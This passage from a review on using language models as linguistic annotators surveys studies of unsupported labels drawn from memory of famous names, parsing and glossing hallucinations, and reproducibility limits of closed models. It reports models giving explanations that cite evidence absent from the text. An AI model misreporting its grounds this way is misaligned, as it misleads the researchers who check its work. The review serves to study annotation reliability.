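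GPT-5.6 Luna gave public figures 359 unsupported labels on the three fields, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the famous person, including all 67 country labels. A check against Wikidata would therefore accept almost all of these labels, even though the researcher ought to reject them, and experts who recognise the names might accept them too.

GPT-5.6 Luna's occupation codes follow neither a policy of using only what the text states nor one of inferring occupation from a recognised name. Wang and Song's prompt doesn't explicitly rule out the second policy. In a newspaper, "Sheryl Crow" nearly always means the singer, so perhaps the name alone "clearly implies" an entertainer. But if the name were enough, the model should have coded an occupation for most of the figures it recognised, and it abstained for more than four in five.

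The labels were also spread unevenly. The rate for occupation was 30.7 points for people who had drawn steady attention on Wikipedia and 7.3 for people whose page views came in a one-month spike. Total page views made no clear difference. Musicians had a rate of 26.5 points, compared with 13.9 for people in film and television. Memory shortcuts can therefore distort comparisons between two groups of famous people, as well as comparisons between famous and obscure people.

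These results come from one inexpensive model, Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes it as the "fast and affordable" member of its family, at a fifth of the price of the flagship Sol, which Wang and Song didn't test. But price matters to anyone with a large corpus to label, so cheaper models are likely candidates for annotation.

### Why a warning about accuracy made things worse

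Wang and Song repeated the test with one of three sentences added to the prompt. The "threat" warned that the researchers would compare the labels with experts' labels and drop inaccurate annotators. The "bonus" offered a reward for each specific label but not for "cannot determine". The third sentence told the model to work as fast as possible. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between public figures and synthetic names for GPT-5.6 Luna when the text did not contain the answer.

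| Field | Standard prompt | Speed | Threat | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.7 | 29.3 |
| Age bracket | 14.9 | 16.8 | 23.1 | 27.4 |
| Country | 6.8 | 11.0 | 16.6 | 14.6 |

The bonus raised the occupation figure by 12.4 points (before rounding), which is easy to understand because an abstention forfeits the reward. The threat raised it by 8.7 points, which is harder to explain because the accurate answer was "cannot determine", so a demand for accuracy should have produced more abstentions. Wang and Song's explanation is that the model treats accuracy as truth about the world. By that standard its memory was reliable, since 603 of the 617 unsupported labels it gave under the threat were true. If the model's output reflects an expectation that experts know who Sheryl Crow is, *entertainment* would be the safe answer and an abstention would count as a missed item.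 The experiment recorded only the model's answers, so this remains an interpretation, but it fits the pattern well.

A penalty for wrong answers, the remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose for guessing, would do little here. Suppose the model assigns a 97% probability to Crow being an entertainer, and a correct answer earns one point while a wrong one loses nine. Answering has an expected score of 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.70, compared with zero for abstaining. The model's confidence in the fact is justified, so answering remains the better choice despite the penalty. Wang and Song recommend defining accuracy in the prompt as fidelity to the text and leaving abstention unpenalised.

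Claude and Gemini hardly reacted on these three fields, staying at or below 0.1 points under every instruction.

### Gender labels and ratings

Gender was the exception to the models' good record. When the text had no pronoun, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed a gender, probably from the first name, about 32% of the time across all names, Claude about 14% and Gemini about 7%. Recognizing the name had no consistent effect. Claude guessed more often for public figures than for synthetic names, Gemini guessed less often, and GPT-5.6 Luna showed no reliable difference. The threat raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rate of guessing to about 50%.

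In a mock screening of job applicants, the models also rated each person's suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, based only on a short note. When the note mentioned only hobbies, a famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points from a baseline of 1.08. GPT-5.6 Luna's average rose by 0.22 points, but this was the only prediction that failed in the held-out test. Claude gave nearly everyone a 5.

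The rating scale had no abstention label. Even if a model abstains reliably when it can, a name may still influence its answer when it has to produce a number. Linguists ask for such numbers when, for instance, they want sentences rated for formality. Names can influence human coders too. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), which adapted an Austrian experiment for language models, reports that the original human coders rated identical statements more favourably when they were attributed to the Greens and less favourably when they were attributed to the far-right FPÖ.

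### A reminder or a mask

Wang and Song tested two remedies. The first reminded the model that the person in the text may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure, and should receive only labels that the text supports. The second replaced every name with a placeholder, [PERSON]. Each remedy reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's memory shortcuts to zero, and accuracy on occupation, age and country stayed at 99% or above when the text contained the answer.

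The reminder and masking had different effects on gender annotation. In texts whose pronouns made the gender clear, the reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy from 85.9% to 77.7%, partly because the model abstained more often. The reminder seems to have made it rely less on evidence it should have used. Masking names raised the accuracy of all three models to 100%, since only the pronouns remained as evidence. However, masking removes a useful cue if the guidelines accept first names as evidence of gender, and it makes the task impossible if the aim is to identify the person.

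The reminder would be false for much of a newspaper corpus, because it tells the model that the person is not the celebrity. That was true of Wang and Song's invented people. The reminder also settles who the text is about, so its success doesn't show that a model can set aside what it knows on request. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that ability in forecasting in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 and asked about later events, some of which fell within the models' training data. The models forecast those events better than events from after their training, and the instruction removed 48% of this advantage. The models' written reasoning seldom mentioned the forbidden knowledge, so reading it would not have exposed the problem. Complying may be easier for a model in annotation, where it can abstain, than in forecasting, where it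 has to give a probability.

Masking removes the name instead of asking the model to ignore it. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) used masking to measure how much a model relies on memory. Claude ranked genes as targets for cancer drugs from a table of measurements, once with the genes' names and once with codes. Across four cancers, an average of 84% of the top 20 stayed the same. The overlap was 90% for a leukaemia where the measurements separated the candidates clearly and 75% for a brain cancer where they didn't. With so few cancers, this difference is only suggestive, but it matches the contrast between clear and missing evidence in Wang and Song's results.

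Masking can also remove information the model needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Anonymization and Information Loss* that models predicted credit downgrades less well from anonymised financial texts, because the hidden names and numbers had carried useful information. In linguistic annotation, a placeholder would hide any case ending on a name and any clue to which verb form agrees with it.

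Wang and Song also compared labels from masked and unmasked versions of the same text. The labels differed on 12.5% of items for GPT-5.6 Luna, 6.3% for Claude and 1.6% for Gemini. The comparison doubles the number of requests, but researchers can run it on a sample to check whether names affect their labels.

### From occupations to linguistic labels

Wang and Song wrote the texts in this experiment to a pattern, and each was only a sentence or two long. Real documents are longer and contain partial clues. Each model answered each prompt only once, and the people were all celebrities on English Wikipedia. The count of shortcuts is also conservative, because it included only labels that matched Wikidata's fact exactly. The biggest limitation for linguists is that the experiment tested occupation, age and country, which are social facts about a person. A model has no comparable store of facts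 about whether a particular *like* is a quotative marker. Applying these results to linguistic annotation is therefore an inference, and it is strongest where somebody has already published the answer.

The date of a text is one such label. A linguist might ask a model to date a passage from its language alone, taking *thou* as a sign of age, for example. *Speak, Memory* (2023) describes a test in which GPT-4 estimated when novels first appeared from 250-word passages. The researchers measured how well it knew each book by hiding characters' names and counting how often it restored them. Its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of the books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. A simpler explanation than better reading is that GPT-4 recognised the novels it knew and recalled their dates, though knowing a whole book might also help it interpret a passage. The gap may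 be different in newer models.

The same researchers asked how much time passes within each passage, which no reference work lists, and found no significant difference between familiar and unfamiliar books. *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics* (2024) cites earlier work in which memorisation affected publication dates but not poetic form. For this reason, labels such as word class may be safer, except in texts whose annotated editions are online.

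A speaker's regional variety is a second likely case. Suppose an interview transcript names the speaker as Paul McCartney, uses standard spelling and contains no regional grammar or vocabulary. If the scheme asks which variety the transcript shows, the correct answer is "cannot determine". A model that recognises McCartney could answer "Liverpool English", which would be true of him but isn't supported by the transcript. Much simpler programs have a related weakness. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) describes classifiers of national varieties of English whose best predictors included *canada* and *trudeau*, which reflect the topic of discussion rather than dialect.

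Masking would help with the interview but not with the novel. Cuccarese notes that a mutation frequency of 42% in colorectal cancer is enough to identify the gene KRAS without its name, and a well-known passage of prose is at least as distinctive. For well-known texts, a linguist can compare the model's errors on famous works with its errors on obscure works from the same period.

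## What do hallucinated annotations look like, and how often do they occur?

Wang and Song's models chose each label from a short list, so the hallucinations in that experiment were all unsupported labels. Many annotation tasks give a model more freedom, such as quoting passages, copying out a sentence with its structure marked, or translating each part of a word. In these tasks, the model can also invent labels and alter the text. Researchers have measured rates from under 1% of words to about half of all sentences, and rates tend to be lower when the model has less to write.

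### Free analysis of a corpus

Curry, Baker and Brookes (2024), in *Generative AI for corpus approaches to discourse studies*, used GPT-4 in ChatGPT with default settings to repeat parts of three published studies. The model is long out of date, so the results don't show how well current models perform, but they record in unusual detail what can go wrong.

In the first replication, the model sorted 72 keywords from online support groups for diabulimia, an eating disorder in which people with diabetes restrict their insulin. It produced ten mostly sensible categories, compared with eleven in the original study. But the researchers gave it only the words, without the posts they came from. It put *problem* under emotional and psychological aspects, whereas the human analysts had read the posts and found that members used the word as a euphemism for diabulimia. When the researchers asked for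 finer categories, the model put *diabetic* under "Patient identification", although a list of words can't show how the members used it.

The second replication used concordance lines, which show each occurrence of a search word with a little context on either side. Human analysts had found that 8 of 106 newspaper lines containing *homosexuals* linked homosexuality to Islam. ChatGPT chose seven other lines, and Curry and colleagues judged that none of them showed a relevant link. One began "Shah and Islam", apparently the name of a British asylum case brought by two women with those surnames. Choosing that line is a misclassification, because the line does contain the misleading word *Islam*. Another line concerned the repeal of a law and didn't mention Islam. ChatGPT also misquoted it, changing *made* to *move*.

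The human analyst also relied on outside knowledge. One of the eight original lines mentioned homosexuals being buried alive under walls, and the analyst counted it because they knew the Taliban did this. The prompt may also have contributed to the model's hallucinations, since it described all the lines as coming from newspapers about Islam. Curry and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT carried content over from one line to another, as if the lines came from a single text. Tichý and colleagues' tool prevents such carryover by sending each item separately.

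In the third replication, which produced the clearest figures, ChatGPT had to find and classify the questions in five extracts from economics articles. The original study had found 47. ChatGPT returned 42, of which 33 were real passages, 8 were inventions and 1 was a second copy of a real passage with the word *First* removed, so 21% of the output was altered input. One invention added "true?" to the end of a statement about regions with high transport costs. The inventions were unevenly distributed, with four among the nine questions from one article and none among the eight from two others.

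Only 28 of ChatGPT's questions matched the original 47. On those 28, it classified the form of the question correctly 86% of the time, its length 75% of the time and its function 18% of the time. It also invented a label, sometimes answering "pointing forward" when the prompt listed "Asking Real Questions and Pointing Forward" as a single function. The researchers' length categories (under 15 words, 16 to 25, and over 26) were a smaller problem, because they leave out questions of exactly 15 or 26 words.

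Brookes repeated the verdict on the second task in the title of a 2024 blog post for the German university FAU, *Concordance analysis is still something that humans do best*. Later studies report mixed results. Forchini and Murphy (2025), in *iThink, therefore iCheck*, compared ChatGPT's analyses of dialogue from two films with those of university instructors, and found the model's work limited and often inconsistent or inaccurate. Graduate students without training in the method tended to rely on ChatGPT too much. Lee's *Generative AI in corpus linguistics*, a review of work up to July 2025, reports better results where researchers gave the model an existing scheme, such as one for marking apologies. The annotations then came close to a human annotator's in quality, although models still struggled with words that have several functions. In freer tasks, models sometimes returned things nobody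 had requested. For example, one researcher asked ChatGPT for examples of the verb *indicate* and also received examples of *suggest*, *highlight* and *show*.

The least constrained task is to ask a model for facts about usage without giving it a corpus. *ai vs corpora*, a comparison on the website English-Corpora.org, finds that models do poorly on questions such as which nouns most often follow *dark*. But Lee cites a 2025 paper from the same website in which models' lists of collocates (words that tend to occur together) were generally better than lists drawn from corpora. In either case, a linguist needs a corpus to check the model's answer.

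### Trees that change the sentence

Parsing has much stricter rules than discourse analysis, but the model still has to write out the whole sentence. In constituency parsing, it groups words into nested phrases and marks them with brackets. For "Dogs chase cats", a common notation is:

(S (NP (NNS Dogs)) (VP (VBP chase) (NP (NNS cats))))

A conventional parser attaches structure to the words it receives, so it can't lose or replace them. A language model generates the words along with the brackets, so the brackets may not match and the words may differ from the original.

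*Constituency Parsing using LLMs* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured both kinds of failure. A revised version covers Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024. When the model was given instructions but no worked examples, 41.6% of its trees for news text were invalid, for instance because a bracket was missing or a slot for one word held none or several. The conventional parser produced no invalid trees.

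Parsing studies usually report an F1 score over all the phrases in the trees, and this score depends heavily on how researchers treat invalid trees. The standard scoring program ignores invalid output, whereas Bai and colleagues gave it zero. They also calculated F1 for the valid trees alone, which shows what a researcher would have reported after discarding the failures.

| Type of text | Invalid trees | F1, valid trees only | F1, all trees |
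|---|---|---|---|
| News | 41.6% | 72.6 | 58.0 |
| Dialogue | 30.9% | 67.5 | 55.8 |
| Forum posts | 43.3% | 67.2 | 53.1 |
| Law | 50.4% | 73.4 | 53.6 |
| Literature | 51.1% | 68.6 | 51.3 |
| Reviews | 27.8% | 64.5 | 53.1 |

Discarding the invalid trees raises the score by about 15 points for news and 20 for law, and it changes how the genres rank. Legal text scores highest among valid trees but falls below news and dialogue when the failures count, while literature drops from third place to last. A linguist who discarded the failures would conclude that the model parses legal text best, although it failed on half of the legal sentences. The remaining sentences are probably not a fair sample either, because in a smaller model that Bai and colleagues examined, unmatched brackets were especially common in long sentences.

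An average of 27.3% of Qwen's trees across the six types of text contained a different number of words from the original, often because the model repeated itself or carried on writing. Another 5.6% had the right number of words but changed at least one of them. The models often altered numbers, nouns and adjectives, for example turning "84" into "81". Adding five worked examples to the prompt reduced the rate at which the model failed to parse at all from 8.1% to 3.8%, but the share of trees with a changed word stayed about the same, at 6.0%. Changed words are the more dangerous kind of error because a tree with one altered number can still have perfect brackets.

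The error analysis used open-weight models. In the same study, GPT-4 scored 73.0 on a random sample of 500 news sentences, with invalid output counted as zero, so it can't have produced invalid output nearly as often as Qwen.

### What ChatGPT did to dependency trees

*ChatGPT is a Potential Zero-Shot Dependency Parser* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller list of what ChatGPT did to its input. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on (its head) and names the relation, such as subject or object. The output is a table with one row per word. In long sentences, ChatGPT left out runs of words or scrambled their order. It sometimes parsed the same sentence twice. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so the researchers had separated the words in advance, but ChatGPT sometimes divided them differently. In sentences from political news, the provider's content filter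 could remove sensitive words from the table.

The researchers discarded every sentence with such a fault because they could not match its rows to the reference. They kept 1,394 of 2,416 English news sentences (58%) and 990 of 1,915 Chinese ones (52%). Among twelve other test sets, the share kept ranged from 44% for Dutch to 88% for Russian. Even on the English sentences they kept, ChatGPT gave only 28.6% of words both the right head and the right relation, compared with about 94% or more for conventional parsers.

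Several of the surviving labels were hallucinated too. In 355 of the 990 Chinese sentences, ChatGPT labelled a direct object *obj* where the reference had *dobj*. Both are real labels, but they come from different schemes, and the reference scheme contained only *dobj*. ChatGPT used both, sometimes in the same sentence. In "One of the pictures shows a flag that was found in Fallujah", it labelled *was* as *acl:pass*, a combination of parts of two real labels that doesn't exist in the English scheme. In 106 of the Chinese sentences, it made a punctuation mark the root, the word on which the whole sentence depends. *Root* is a permitted label, but nothing in any sentence supports giving it to a bracket or a comma.

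Results for GPT-4o, a later commercial model, differ widely. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that the model gave only 7.9% of words the right head and relation, in trees that broke basic rules of tree structure. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, report more than 90%. They asked for word classes first, then heads, then relations, in a simple table. They also trained models further on parsed sentences, so the prompt and the table may not account for the whole difference. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with using the 7.9% figure as evidence that language models can't produce coherent trees.

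*Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* also tested GPT-4 on a much narrower task. The model had to evaluate only the ambiguous prepositional phrase in each of 20 sentences, such as "I saw the man with the telescope", and it was right 95% of the time. Twenty sentences are very few, but the contrast suggests that a model can correctly answer a question about structure and still fail to write the structure out.

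### Glosses for little-documented languages

Linguists who document a language often publish its texts with a gloss under each word that gives the meaning or grammatical function of each part. In Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, the word *ragäλin* in a sentence meaning "Who licked the butter out of it?" has four parts, glossed as IV (a noun class), *lick*, Q (a question marker) and QUOT (a marker of quoted speech). Nobody can list every permitted gloss in advance, because the grammatical labels form a closed set but the meanings don't.

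In *CWoMP*, Alper, Rice and colleagues (2026) counted what they call illegal glosses, which never occur in the training data for the language, in the output of GlossLM. GlossLM is a specialised model, not a commercial chatbot, and it spells out glosses character by character. Its developers trained it on glossed text from many languages and then on the language in question.

| Language | Training sentences | Illegal glosses |
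|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 31 | 44.84% |
| Lezgi | 701 | 7.07% |
| Natugu | 791 | 5.31% |
| Nyangbo | 2,100 | 0.42% |
| Tsez | 3,558 | 0.95% |
| Uspanteko | 9,774 | 4.02% |
| Arapaho | 39,501 | 4.48% |

Alper and colleagues report an overall rate of 4.27% across all predictions. About three quarters of the test sentences are in Arapaho, so this is close to the rate for Arapaho alone. The unweighted average across the seven languages is 9.6%.

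Gitksan, a language of British Columbia, stands out because its 31 training sentences contain so little of its vocabulary. In an average test sentence, about 45% of the word parts had not occurred in training, compared with under 1% for Tsez. The model had never seen the right gloss for those parts, so it could either reuse a known gloss that didn't fit or spell out a new one. The amount of data isn't the only influence, since Arapaho has a higher rate than Nyangbo even though it has almost 19 times as many training sentences. More of Arapaho's test vocabulary was also new.

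An illegal gloss isn't always a hallucination. GlossLM correctly glossed a Gitksan word as *police* without seeing that gloss in training, probably because the word is an English loan and also appears in the sentence's translation. Other illegal glosses are inventions. In a Tsez sentence translated as "I can", GlossLM wrote *unable*. In another, it changed PST.UNW, the tag for a past event the speaker didn't witness, to PST.UW, which looks like a real tag but isn't one.

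Alper and colleagues built a rival system, CWoMP, that can only choose from a stored list of word parts and their glosses. This prevents it from inventing glosses, but it can still choose wrong ones. For Gitksan, its output needed about 68 corrections for every 100 glosses. In a sentence meaning "We will want the support of young men to help us", it glossed *litxwhl*, a form of the verb "stand", as *axe*, a permitted label with little or no basis in the text. It did this even after the researchers had added the missing entries to its list. Because each gloss came with a stored spelling, the system also altered the input, replacing the start of the word with *luuhligyootxw*.

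The study has no such count for commercial models, and the 44.84% shouldn't be used as an estimate for them. But a chatbot given 31 glossed sentences in its prompt has the same gap in vocabulary and may fill it with words from better-known languages. A model asked for Old English lemmas is equally free to return a headword that no dictionary contains.

### Choosing from a closed list

Invented labels are rare when the prompt lists every permitted label. Rathore, Deb and colleagues (2024), in *SSP*, used GPT-4 to label word classes in Faroese, Gothic and Swiss German and to find names in five African languages. The prompt listed the 17 word classes or four types of name, and the model had to copy out each word beside its tag. Fewer than 1% of words were missing or had an invalid tag. But without hand-labelled examples from the language, the best GPT-4 set-up scored about 80 out of 100 on word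 classes, so roughly one word in five had a permitted but wrong label. With such examples, the score rose to 88. On names, the scores were about 72 without examples and 75 with them.

The researchers' program gave each missing or invalid item a default tag, which in the name task meant "not a name". This repair is common and practical, but it hides the failure, because in the finished data the default tag looks like a label the model produced.

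The labels also depended on the worked examples in the prompt. In one Swiss German sentence, the model correctly labelled *isch* ("is") as an auxiliary. When the researchers relabelled every auxiliary in the examples as a verb, the model labelled *isch* in the same sentence as a verb too. This is defensible, because the examples help define the annotation scheme, but a mistake in them can spread through a corpus.

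Newer models make far fewer mistakes when they choose from a fixed set of labels. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* used GPT-5 on 143,933 concordance lines containing forms of *consider*. The model first decided whether each use was evaluative, as in "They consider him intelligent". For the evaluative uses, it then chose between three forms of complement: nothing (as in that example), *to be* or *as*. Accuracy on both decisions was above 98%. This was much better than in Curry and colleagues' study, which also used concordance lines and had seven wrong choices. But the later study had a better model, a narrower question and a long prompt with criteria and difficult cases, and nobody has separated the effects of these three differences.

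An error rate of 2% over the whole set would leave about 2,900 wrong labels. The accuracy figure doesn't distinguish misreadings of the sentence from labels with no basis in it. Wang and Song could tell the two apart only because they wrote texts that lacked the answer.

A closed list can contain a distinction that doesn't exist, and a model may apply it very consistently. *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (2025) describes a test of this on a model's internal representations of sentences. Sentences that linguists treat as one construction, such as the simple transitive, fell into separate clusters. A linguist who had hypothesized that these were two constructions would have found support for the idea, with an F-score of 0.94. In nearly every case, the false constructions were easier to tell apart than the real ones. This is partly expected, because clusters drawn from a set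 of representations should be easy to separate using those same representations. The model might also have found something that linguists had missed, so the researchers read the sentences to check. For annotation, the result means that clean, repeatable labels don't prove that the categories are real.

### Explanations that cite missing evidence

Researchers often ask a model to explain each label so that they can check it. In the second replication by Curry and colleagues, the explanations added more errors. After ChatGPT had chosen its seven lines, the researchers asked in what ways these referred to the relationship between homosexuality and Islam. ChatGPT sorted all seven into five kinds of relationship, though the researchers found no relevant relationship in any of them. It described the line about repealing a law as being about "encouraging hatred of homosexuals in relation to Islam".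 The line mentions hatred but not Islam, and the article was about Section 28, a British law. The question was worded as if the relationship existed, so ChatGPT would have had to withdraw its earlier choice to answer accurately.

When asked to try again, ChatGPT picked out five lines as examples of a link, but its explanation for each was that it "was not directly related to Islam". It also described one of these lines as being about religious organisations that employed non-believers and homosexuals, though the line mentions no organisation. The line contains the address of a travel website for Morocco, and the rest is about the age of consent in Britain.

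All seven explanations were unfounded, but they came from one conversation with an old model, so they don't establish a rate for current models. The behaviour still occurs in at least one newer model. GPT-5.6 Luna's explanation for the garden sentence, that the singer "is identified as an entertainer", also refers to evidence that the text doesn't contain.

Linguists disagree about how useful explanations are. Lee reports Zappavigna's argument that models are easier to scrutinise than conventional corpus software, because a researcher can ask for a reason and correct it. Davies replies that models are generally no better than people at analysing their own decisions. The two positions concern different uses of an explanation, which is weak evidence of how the model reached a label but can be valuable as a claim about the text that a linguist can check. Tichý and colleagues were able to assess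 the grammatical reasons given in the explanations for *to handa*, and found them sound. A linguist can also require the model to quote the words that support a label and then check that they appear in the passage, although a real quotation may still fail to support the label.

### Why fact-recall scores are a poor guide

Many of the hallucination scores that developers and independent testers publish for commercial models come from tests of factual recall, so they are a limited guide to choosing an annotation model. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate or that external evidence doesn't support. Recall tests such as SimpleQA measure factual accuracy, while annotation depends mostly on whether the evidence supports the model's output.

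The scores also depend on how testers treat abstentions. On SimpleQA, o4-mini's error rate was almost four times GPT-5-mini's, largely because GPT-5-mini abstained so often. Among only the questions each model attempted, the error rates were 79% for o4-mini and 57% for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's advantage disappeared when the questions stated that abstaining would earn nothing. That condition is the closest to an annotation prompt that demands a label for every item, so GPT-5-mini might offer a linguist no advantage despite its much better published score.

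Good recall can even do harm, since a model needs it to answer from memory instead of from the text. But models with good recall don't always do this. All three models that Wang and Song tested recognised nearly all the public figures, and only GPT-5.6 Luna supplied their occupations from memory.

Recall tests also leave out much of what annotation requires. Short answers to factual questions don't show whether a model can copy a forty-word sentence without changing a number, or follow one annotation scheme without mixing in a similar one. Even for a single model, the hallucination rate depends heavily on the task. GPT-4 made up 8 of the 42 questions it reported from economics articles, but when it tagged words using a closed list of tags, fewer than 1% of the words were missing or had an invalid tag.

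## What difference does it make that the model is closed-source?

Both closed-source and open-weight models hallucinate when they annotate. The closed-source ChatGPT invented questions in economics articles, and the open-weight Qwen2.5-72B produced invalid trees for two in five news sentences. There is good evidence that researchers have fewer ways to investigate hallucinations in closed models, but not that closed models hallucinate more.

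### Do closed models make more errors?

Withholding a model's weights doesn't change how it generates a label, so there is no obvious reason why closed models should hallucinate more. In the broadest current comparison, by Tichý and colleagues, the best closed and open-weight models performed about equally well across nine tasks. Google's Gemini models led, with the largest open-weight models (Kimi, Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek) close behind. GLM models came first on two tasks, modernising early spelling (97.98%) and judging whether film reviews were positive (95.25%). OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did less well overall, but the researchers tested their largest models only on the *like* task because of the cost. On that task, Claude Fable 5.1 beat every open-weight model but lost to a much cheaper Gemini model.

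Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that runs on an ordinary consumer computer, came within 2.5 points of the best model on word classes in eighteenth-century letters. But on the grammatical number of Old English nouns it scored 61%, against about 98% for the best model.

These figures measure accuracy, which doesn't separate hallucinations from misclassifications. The researchers also tested fewer than half of the possible model-task pairs. Wang and Song isolated unsupported labels, but they tested only closed-source models, which differed widely.

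Other comparisons are narrower. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a 2025 guide to combining human and model ratings, reports that proprietary models did significantly better on its tasks. *Value Faces* (2026) compared several open-weight models for annotating the values expressed in chat logs. Gemma 3 27B gave unreadable output 0.8% of the time, and the others did so 2% to 49% of the time. The researchers chose Gemma partly because it agreed closely with GPT-5.2, assuming that stronger proprietary models annotate better, but such agreement can't reveal errors that both models make.

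### Was the corpus in the training data?

Linguists usually test a model on a sample that has reference labels, then apply it to text that has none. If the model's training data included the sample and its labels, its score will be too high and will be a poor guide to its accuracy on the unlabelled text. Linguists can't check for this in a closed model because they can't inspect its training data.

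Researchers can test indirectly whether a model was trained on a corpus, for example by asking it to complete a sentence from that corpus. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) point out that such tests detect only text the model has memorised almost word for word, and that some providers filter out answers that closely match the training data. A model that doesn't complete the sentence correctly may therefore still have been trained on the corpus.

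Balloccu and colleagues focused on another route, in which researchers hand over the data themselves. They audited papers on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from ChatGPT's first year. Of the 212 relevant papers, 90 had used the web interface, whose terms let OpenAI train on whatever users typed. The terms for the API, through which programs send requests, had also allowed this until March 2023 but then ruled it out. The 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets, including more than 95% of the material in each of 142 datasets. Some prompts also included the correct labels.

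The audit shows that OpenAI received the data under terms that permitted training, but not whether OpenAI trained on them or how much this would have raised any score. Balloccu and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT, after updates, improved on benchmarks it had already been exposed to. Use of the web interface fell quickly once the API opened, so the figures describe an early period, not current practice. The risk of contamination remains, and Tichý and colleagues keep their inputs, outputs and logs private partly to prevent it.

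Open-weight models also present this obstacle, because a linguist can't tell from the weights which texts went into training. Only a few developers, such as those of Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, also publish the training data. A linguist can search that data for the corpus, but according to the norming guide, these fully open models perform less well than closed models or those with only open weights.

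### Probabilities and internal states

An open-weight model gives a probability for every possible next token. A linguist who asks whether *handa* is singular or plural can compare the probabilities of "singular", "plural" and "cannot determine", and see whether the model's answer was only slightly more probable than the alternatives.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, note that some closed services return probabilities for the words the model produced. They know of none since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early commercial models, that gives probabilities for words the researcher chooses. This limit matters more when the model itself is the object of study. The most reliable way to test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar is to compare the probabilities it gives to a grammatical sentence and a minimally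 different ungrammatical one. With a closed model, the researcher has to ask it which sentence is correct, and the answer also depends on how well the model can talk about grammar.

For annotation, the usual substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. Michaelov and colleagues warn that this stated confidence need not be related to the model's own probabilities. Tichý and colleagues show one run in which a linguist could have used stated confidence to find the doubtful items, and another in which the model was too confident for this to help. Each project therefore has to check stated confidence against its own reference labels.

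Without access to the model's internal states, an outsider also can't trace how an unsupported label arose. They can only change the input and compare the answers, as Wang and Song did with names. This works on a closed model because it needs only text output, but it can't show how the model gets from the name to the label.

### The service around the model

A linguist who types a sentence into a chat service is using more than a language model. The provider may add hidden instructions before the prompt, filter the answer, search the web or draw on stored information about the user. Nobody outside the company can tell which component produced a given behaviour, which Michaelov and colleagues call a credit assignment problem.

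Some hallucinations are hard to diagnose when the model is closed-source. If a word is missing from the output, the model may have dropped it, or a content filter may have removed it, as happened with political news in Lin and colleagues' study. If the service can search the web, a correct analysis of a famous passage may come from a published edition rather than from the passage itself. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) adds that a chat service with its memory switched on can tailor its coding to the user. A linguist who has spent weeks discussing a hypothesis with the service might receive labels that favour the hypothesis, while a colleague using the same prompt might not.

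Using the API avoids some of these problems, since the researcher writes more of the instructions and controls more of the settings. However, the same input can still produce different outputs. Providers rarely disclose the hardware or numerical precision they use, and either can affect the output.

### Versions that change and disappear

A product name such as ChatGPT can refer to different models in different months. Even a named model may have several versions. Michaelov and colleagues count three of GPT-4o, and the provider can change which one is the default. They also cite a test in which the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions.

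*Large corpora and large language models* (Morin and Marttinen Larsson, 2025) gives a linguistic example. The task was to separate evaluative uses of the English *consider* construction ("I also consider Zelda II as one of my favorites") from other uses of *consider* ("I hope he considers running"). Only 11.5% of 200 random examples from the web were evaluative, so sorting examples by hand would have taken a long time.

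In November 2024, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 500 sentences that they had already classified. Claude then classified 100 more in small batches, and the researchers explained its mistakes after each batch. On the next 100 sentences, without corrections, its accuracy was only 67%. Further rounds of feedback raised this to 93% on 101 new sentences. Accuracy was again 93% on a final test of 102 sentences, which the researchers had labelled without looking at Claude's answers. The process took about an hour.

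Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Morin and Marttinen Larsson used a different account in another country to give it the transcript and data from the earlier training, followed by the same 102 test sentences. The counts in the last three rows follow from the published scores.

| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 92% |
| Precision | 88.1% | 94% |
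| Recall | 94.9% | 85% |
| Other uses wrongly labelled evaluative | 5 | 2 |
| Evaluative uses missed | 2 | 6 |
| Total labelled evaluative (true number: 39) | 42 | 35 |

Morin and Marttinen Larsson call the two sets of scores highly similar, and they are similar in accuracy, but the older version found too many evaluative uses and the newer one too few. If a linguist labelled nineteenth-century texts with the older version and twentieth-century texts with the newer one, the construction would appear to decline by a sixth even if English hadn't changed.

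The difference could matter more in ordinary web text, where evaluative uses are rarer than in the test. If the error rates were the same there, about 39% of Claude 3.5's evaluative labels would be wrong, compared with about 22% of Claude 3.7's. These estimates are rough because they are based on only a few errors. Each version was also tested only once, so some of the gap may be chance. The scores don't show which errors had a basis in the sentence.

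Running each version several times would help settle the matter, but nobody outside Anthropic can now do this. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model, including the 3.5 and 3.7 versions, between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. The article on *consider* appeared in April 2025, so both versions were retired within about a year of its publication. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 and o4-mini, among others, for shutdown on 23 October 2026. If that went ahead, nobody can check whether GPT-4 would still invent questions in Curry and colleagues' economics articles.

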